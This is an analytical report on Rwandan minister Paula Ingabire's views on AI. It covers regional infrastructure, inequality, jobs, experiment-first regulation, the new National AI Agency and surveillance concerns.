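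Money is a better explanation for the stalled data centre. Microsoft wanted Kenya to guarantee that public bodies would buy a set amount of computing each year, but the government would not promise as much as Microsoft asked, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the state investment agency, said that G42 also wanted state guarantees, which would have left taxpayers liable for a private investment. The treasury withheld its approval.

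Nobody has formally cancelled the project, and the companies may return with a smaller one. In September 2026 the original project was still Microsoft's "most stalled African project", according to Whitehead (2026) in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*. Meanwhile, Digital Realty launched a data centre in Nairobi the same month, according to allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026). A Greek energy company has also proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*.

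The failure supports Ingabire's case for combining demand, because five governments could have shared a guarantee that was too large for one. It also shows that combining demand requires contracts, which would have committed each treasury to spending for years ahead. Rwanda had secured under 2% of the cost of its own AI policy when the policy began.

### Sharing power, data and rules

Ingabire proposes an East African energy pool, so that if AI suddenly raised demand for electricity in one country, a neighbour with a surplus would supply the difference. Rwanda has good reason to want this, because its total generating capacity is about 406 megawatts and a single 100-megawatt AI centre would take about a quarter of it. But the pool would only work if some members had power to spare. Kenya has a nominal surplus of 600 megawatts above its peak demand of about 2,400, and it needs some of that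 as a reserve.

For now the need is smaller than such plans imply. An industry report put the load of all East Africa's working data centres at 30 megawatts in 2025. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer quoted by allAfrica, recommends small modular centres beside geothermal or solar plants, which would not have to wait years for a stronger grid. Rwanda could host one without waiting for its neighbours.

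She wanted data to flow across borders so that developers could train models on records from several countries and governments could lawfully use data centres in neighbouring countries. She said that Smart Africa and other institutions were working on the necessary frameworks. She also wanted African countries to follow a single strategy, for which the African Union had already set out the main elements. They would invest together in "AI hotspots" where developers could test applications and then expand them. Kristalina Georgieva of the IMF supported the regional approach and suggested that countries treat skilled people, too, as a shared resource.

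Ingabire made similar appeals before she spoke much about AI. In 2019 she urged African governments to act together on digital technology, according to Mobile World Live's *Minister calls for Africa-wide digital effort*. Her best-documented remarks from a Transform Africa Summit are in Benamara's 2023 interview, *Harmonized Regulations and Policies Key to Innovation and Growth in Africa*. She said a start-up might have to deal with more than 20 sets of regulations to grow across the continent, and called a single African digital market by 2030 "a very realistic goal". At the time, only about five countries had ratified the agreement that formally establishes Smart Africa.

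That interview does not mention AI. The 2025 summit in Conakry was devoted to AI, but The New Times' *Kagame on AI* reports the president's speech, and there is little record of any contribution by Ingabire.

She has also tried to organise this kind of work in Rwanda through the Digital and AI Compact, a plan the country is developing with the World Bank, other donors and private companies. It covers infrastructure, data, skills and support for local products. She presented it on a Wednesday, probably 18 March 2026, since Broadcast Media Africa's *Rwanda Embraces Next Phase Of Digital Transformation Through AI Compact* (2026) appeared on 20 March. ITWeb Africa reported that she promised "coordinated investments and measurable outcomes", but the published quotations include no sums, targets or dates.

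## Which harms does she fear, and how does she think AI should be regulated?

Ingabire warns most clearly about inequality. At Davos in January 2025, the moderator of the inclusion panel asked her whether AI might close the digital divide. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she replied that she had just come from a session on small states, where a main point was that "if we're not careful, AI will exacerbate the digital divide". allAfrica quoted the sentence as her own view. She was reporting a discussion, but she evidently agreed, because she went straight on to ways of avoiding that outcome: wider access to computing power and AI models, and more people trained to use them.

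### Rich and poor countries

AI can help a poor country and still leave it further behind if richer countries gain more. Kristalina Georgieva of the IMF told the other Davos panel that advanced economies and low-income countries had a gap of about 50% in their ability to turn AI into growth. If that means poor countries would get half the benefit, AI that made rich economies 4% larger would make poor ones only 2% larger.

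Ingabire wants small countries to plan together. Rwanda worked with Singapore in 2024 on a playbook to help small states prepare for AI, and she said Commonwealth members were forming a similar coalition. Such advice is easy to share, but it doesn't provide the chips and devices she says these countries lack.

### Town and countryside

Within Rwanda, farmers are among the people most likely to miss out on AI's benefits. Ingabire told donors in September 2026 that "a brilliant model that requires an expensive smartphone and continuous broadband" would not help many farmers. She wants AI services to work by voice, on basic phones and, where possible, without a connection. Rwanda already has a similar service that does not use AI. More than 1.5 million farmers have registered on a government platform to order subsidised seed and fertiliser through USSD, text menus that work on basic phones without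 internet access.

The farmers' voice assistant, Tunga, takes questions in Kinyarwanda through the agriculture ministry's call centre and passes unclear ones to a human expert. The government wants farm advice to reach 69% of farmers, more than 2.5 million people, by 2029, up from 35% in 2023. If each asked one question a year and Tunga could still answer only 60% of them correctly, a million questions would need a human. Ingabire did not say how many of the other 40% Tunga had passed on and how many it had got wrong, which matters because a farmer may act on a confident wrong answer.

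### Women

There is much less on record from Ingabire about women. On the inclusion panel, it was Fatoumata Ba who said that roughly half of women had no broadband, that many lacked digital skills, and that women entrepreneurs in Africa faced a funding gap of $42 billion. As an example of what can help, Robert F. Smith said that partners of the EDISON Alliance had put health kiosks beside phone towers in India, and that women who would not travel to a clinic used them.

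To have a say in what AI does, women would have to help choose the problems, collect the data and run the projects, not just get online. Ingabire's main argument for African AI is that people know their own problems best. That argument also supports involving women, since a team of men in Kigali could overlook what pregnant women need, much as a team in California could. It is unclear whether she has made this connection in public.

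### Jobs

Ingabire spoke most fully about jobs in her podcast interview with Ntayombya, reported in The New Times' *AI has potential to create jobs with higher economic value*. "Maybe the question shouldn't be jobs lost," she said. She thought it better to ask which tasks would disappear, because people may keep their jobs while AI takes over parts of them. She expected AI to displace some jobs and create others of higher economic value, but she did not expect automation to replace people entirely, "at least not in the immediate future".

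How many jobs are lost to AI depends on more than the number of tasks it can do. Suppose a district office has ten clerks who spend half their time copying data from forms, and AI takes over the copying. The office could keep all ten and serve twice as many people, or keep only five, depending on its budget and demand for the service. Ingabire seems aware of this. In October 2026 she told young people that Rwanda needed higher productivity while businesses expanded and hired, allAfrica reported.

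Her remedy is for schools and universities to revise their courses so that graduates know which tasks in their profession AI will take over, and for workers to retrain. She told the young people that they could learn online without returning to formal education. In these remarks she did not estimate how many jobs Rwanda might lose, or discuss support for people who lose work and cannot retrain.

Georgieva said on the Davos panel with Ingabire that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Some of these jobs would become more productive and others might disappear. In October 2026 Georgieva said that AI could augment, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of jobs worldwide, and called its effect on work a "slow-moving tsunami", according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

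*Africa’s AI Productivity Push Needs a Talent-Pipeline Strategy* (2026) reports lower 2025 estimates from the International Labour Organization, at 34% of jobs in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. These cover only generative AI, which produces text or images, and that may explain part of the difference. Both sets of figures suggest that Rwanda has fewer jobs at risk than rich countries, but also fewer that AI could improve.

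The average may hide a problem for the young people Rwanda is training. Clerical work is the most exposed, and exposure has also risen in highly digital professions. The same article cites Stanford research on American workers aged 22 to 25, which found that employment in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The researchers do not claim that AI alone caused the gap, and Rwanda's labour market is very different. But if employers use AI for the simple work that beginners used to do, a course in digital skills may not lead to a first job.

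Africa's young workforce was the theme of the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. Tih (2025), in *Africa’s Innovation Potential Takes Center Stage at Kigali AI Summit*, places Ingabire on the panel "Africa and the AI Opportunity" but quotes her on ethics, not jobs. A year later she told The New Times that countries that moved early would capture "the high value jobs that follow". She seems to think that adopting AI too late threatens employment at least as much as AI itself does.

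### Experiment first, then regulate

Ingabire wants her government to use AI before regulating it. On the inclusion panel, she said it would try AI in public services, learn how people use it, and then write rules that also help private companies innovate. "We can't only put on a hat of regulations and policymaking," she said.

A tax office, for example, might test software that selects returns for inspection and find that it flags small traders too often because their records are poor. The government could then require any company selling such software to check for that error, a rule officials might not have thought of without the trial.

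Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, argues in allAfrica that a regulator who cannot interpret a risk assessment cannot tell whether a company is obeying the rules. Mugisha therefore defends Rwanda's decision to train people before legislating, but thinks it is now time for a law.

The drawback is that the first people to use a system use it before the rules exist. People who dislike a tax office's software can't switch to another tax office, as they could with a company's chatbot. A ministry that has paid for a system and announced it also has reason to judge the trial leniently. Some protections therefore have to be in place before a trial starts, such as a human who can overturn the software's decision, a commitment to publish the results, and a level of error at which the trial stops.

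### The drone precedent

Ingabire cites Rwanda's drone regulations as the precedent. The American company Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone in 2016. In 2018 the government adopted performance-based rules, which set the level of safety a flight had to reach and required operators to show how they would reach it. Such rules can cover aircraft that nobody has designed yet, whereas a list of approved equipment soon goes out of date. Zipline is still expanding in Rwanda, and in June 2026 the Cabinet agreed to lease it state land in Karongi District.

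This history only partly fits her sequence, because Rwanda had issued its first drone regulations earlier in 2016, before Zipline began deliveries, and improved them later. Safety was also the responsibility of the civil aviation authority rather than the ministry promoting the technology.

AI is harder to supervise than drones because its failures are less visible. A drone crash leaves wreckage, but if a diagnostic tool misses one more patient in every hundred, a clinic will probably not notice unless someone compares the tool's answers with confirmed diagnoses. For AI, the equivalent of a performance rule would be a maximum error rate that a developer would have to meet for each language and group of patients before clinics used the tool.

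### Ethical guidelines and binding law

Ingabire thinks AI can be overseen without holding back innovation. "For us, these two things coexist," she said at the Kigali summit, according to Tih. She pointed to the ethical guidelines that accompany the National AI Policy, which she said address bias and discrimination. The policy rests on five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, justice, and "explicability", meaning that people can understand how a system reaches its results.

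One of Ingabire's examples shows the limits of guidelines. In her farming speech she praised Apollo, a service in Zambia that uses satellite images and other data to help farmers without a credit history get finance. If a lender trained such a system on past loans that had gone mostly to men with large plots, it might score a woman with a small plot too low, however well she farmed. Guidelines would direct the developer to prevent this but would not give the woman a right to an explanation or an appeal.

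Rwanda's data protection law, passed in October 2021, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are made only by automated processing. Companies that handle personal data must therefore already obey some binding rules on AI.

The law does not cover physical dangers. Mugisha points out that dealers in Rwanda sell imported cars with self-driving hardware, although nobody has certified the feature for local use. If a driver switched it on and hit someone, it is unclear under Rwandan law who would be liable. Mugisha wants an AI Act, modelled on the European Union's, that would require both developers and the organisations using high-risk systems to keep assessing the risks. Ingabire's sequence allows for such a law, but the government has been experimenting under the policy for more than three years, and she has not said what it would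 need to learn before legislating.

### The National AI Agency

The Cabinet approved the National AI Agency on 8 June 2026. Its mandate covers ethics and safety as well as research, skills, industry growth, commercialisation and the use of AI in government. Ingabire called it "Rwanda's central engine for AI implementation" in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*. She listed five problems it should solve, none of them about safety or fairness: slow implementation and shortages of usable data, computing power, talent and investment.

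The mixture of roles predates the agency, which, according to iAfrica, takes over from the AI office in Ingabire's ministry. The OECD describes plans for that office to promote AI in government and business, coordinate the policy and monitor the results.

The agency's first senior appointments also suggest an emphasis on promoting AI. On 27 October 2026 President Kagame named chiefs of operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, allAfrica reported. The operations chief, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously ran the AI Scaling Hub, which aims to spread the use of AI. Safety staff may be appointed later, but Mugisha found no clear power in the agency's mandate to make anyone comply.

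In the United States, a single commission similarly promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress separated the two jobs after critics complained that the commission was too close to the companies it supervised. Rwanda's agency would also be tempted to go easy on tools it had helped launch, because banning one would count against its own record. *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most*, a 2026 allAfrica editorial, proposes judging the agency by its benefits to farmers, health care, businesses and young people. Those measures are sensible, but the agency would get no credit under them for stopping a harmful project.

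There is a practical case for a single agency. Ingabire said AI work was scattered across institutions, none of which had a mandate to lead it. Rwanda also has few specialists, and two agencies competing for them might both end up weak. But existing regulators, rather than a second AI agency, could have the power to stop a system. The medicines regulator could decide on diagnostic tools and the central bank on credit scoring, with the AI agency lending them experts. Ingabire says the agency will not replace Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works on governance and regulatory experiments. But by her description, the centre develops policy and brings organisations together, and does not enforce rules.

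### Surveillance and personal data

A government that uses AI widely also learns more about its citizens, and Rwanda's has been accused of spying on its critics. In July 2021 Amnesty International reported that the Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and might have targeted more than 3,500 activists, journalists and politicians. Amnesty found traces of the spyware on the phone of Carine Kanimba, whose father, the government critic Paul Rusesabagina, was then in prison in Rwanda. The government denied using Pegasus and said it lacked the technical capability.

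The accusation was about spyware, but AI makes it much easier to search messages and recordings once someone has collected them. Ordinary public services also produce sensitive records. Ingabire told the farming forum that Rwanda's platforms had created "a growing digital footprint" of its farm economy, and listed "government intelligence" among her four priorities, by which she meant forecasting harvests and directing subsidies. She also asked for rules on data, mainly so that innovators could build on it responsibly.

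Ingabire cites the data protection law as part of the groundwork for the agency. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) calls the Data Protection Office a guardian of "data ethics and trust". The office belongs to the National Cyber Security Authority, a state body. It can restrain a company fairly easily, but its ability to investigate the security services is much less certain.

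### Trust in AI

People in poorer countries may trust AI more than people in rich ones. Bill Thomas, who led the consultancy KPMG, told Ingabire's Davos panel that trust was "in the 80s and the 90s" in markets at risk of being left behind, and that scepticism was highest where access was greatest. In June 2025 Ingabire joined a panel on this subject in Tianjin, China. The World Economic Forum's *Who Trusts the Machines?* (2025) introduces the panel by comparing the 72% of Chinese consumers who trusted AI in 2024 with 32% of Americans. It does not describe Ingabire's views.

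High trust would help Ingabire spread AI quickly. It also makes independent testing more important, because patients who trust a tool are less likely to question a wrong diagnosis.

### Risks that cross borders

Ingabire said at Davos that dealing with AI's risks would require "regional and global collaboration" on safeguards. Rwanda is a small market, so a foreign developer might leave rather than redesign a product to meet its rules. Several countries with the same rules would have more influence. The Kigali summit's declaration proposed an Africa AI Council to strengthen cooperation and governance, according to KT Press. Ingabire has not said in detail which safeguards she wants or who should enforce them.

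Her views on states misusing AI, and on people losing control of very advanced systems, are also unclear. Her best-known remarks refer to "risks" in general, and the ones she named in Kigali were bias and discrimination. She may have discussed state misuse or loss of control elsewhere, and her silence here does not mean that she dismisses them, since she usually talks about farming, clinics and jobs. Learning by experiment works best when a trial can reveal the harm and officials can undo it. A small trial in one ministry would reveal little about either danger, so governments would need to agree on some limits in advance.
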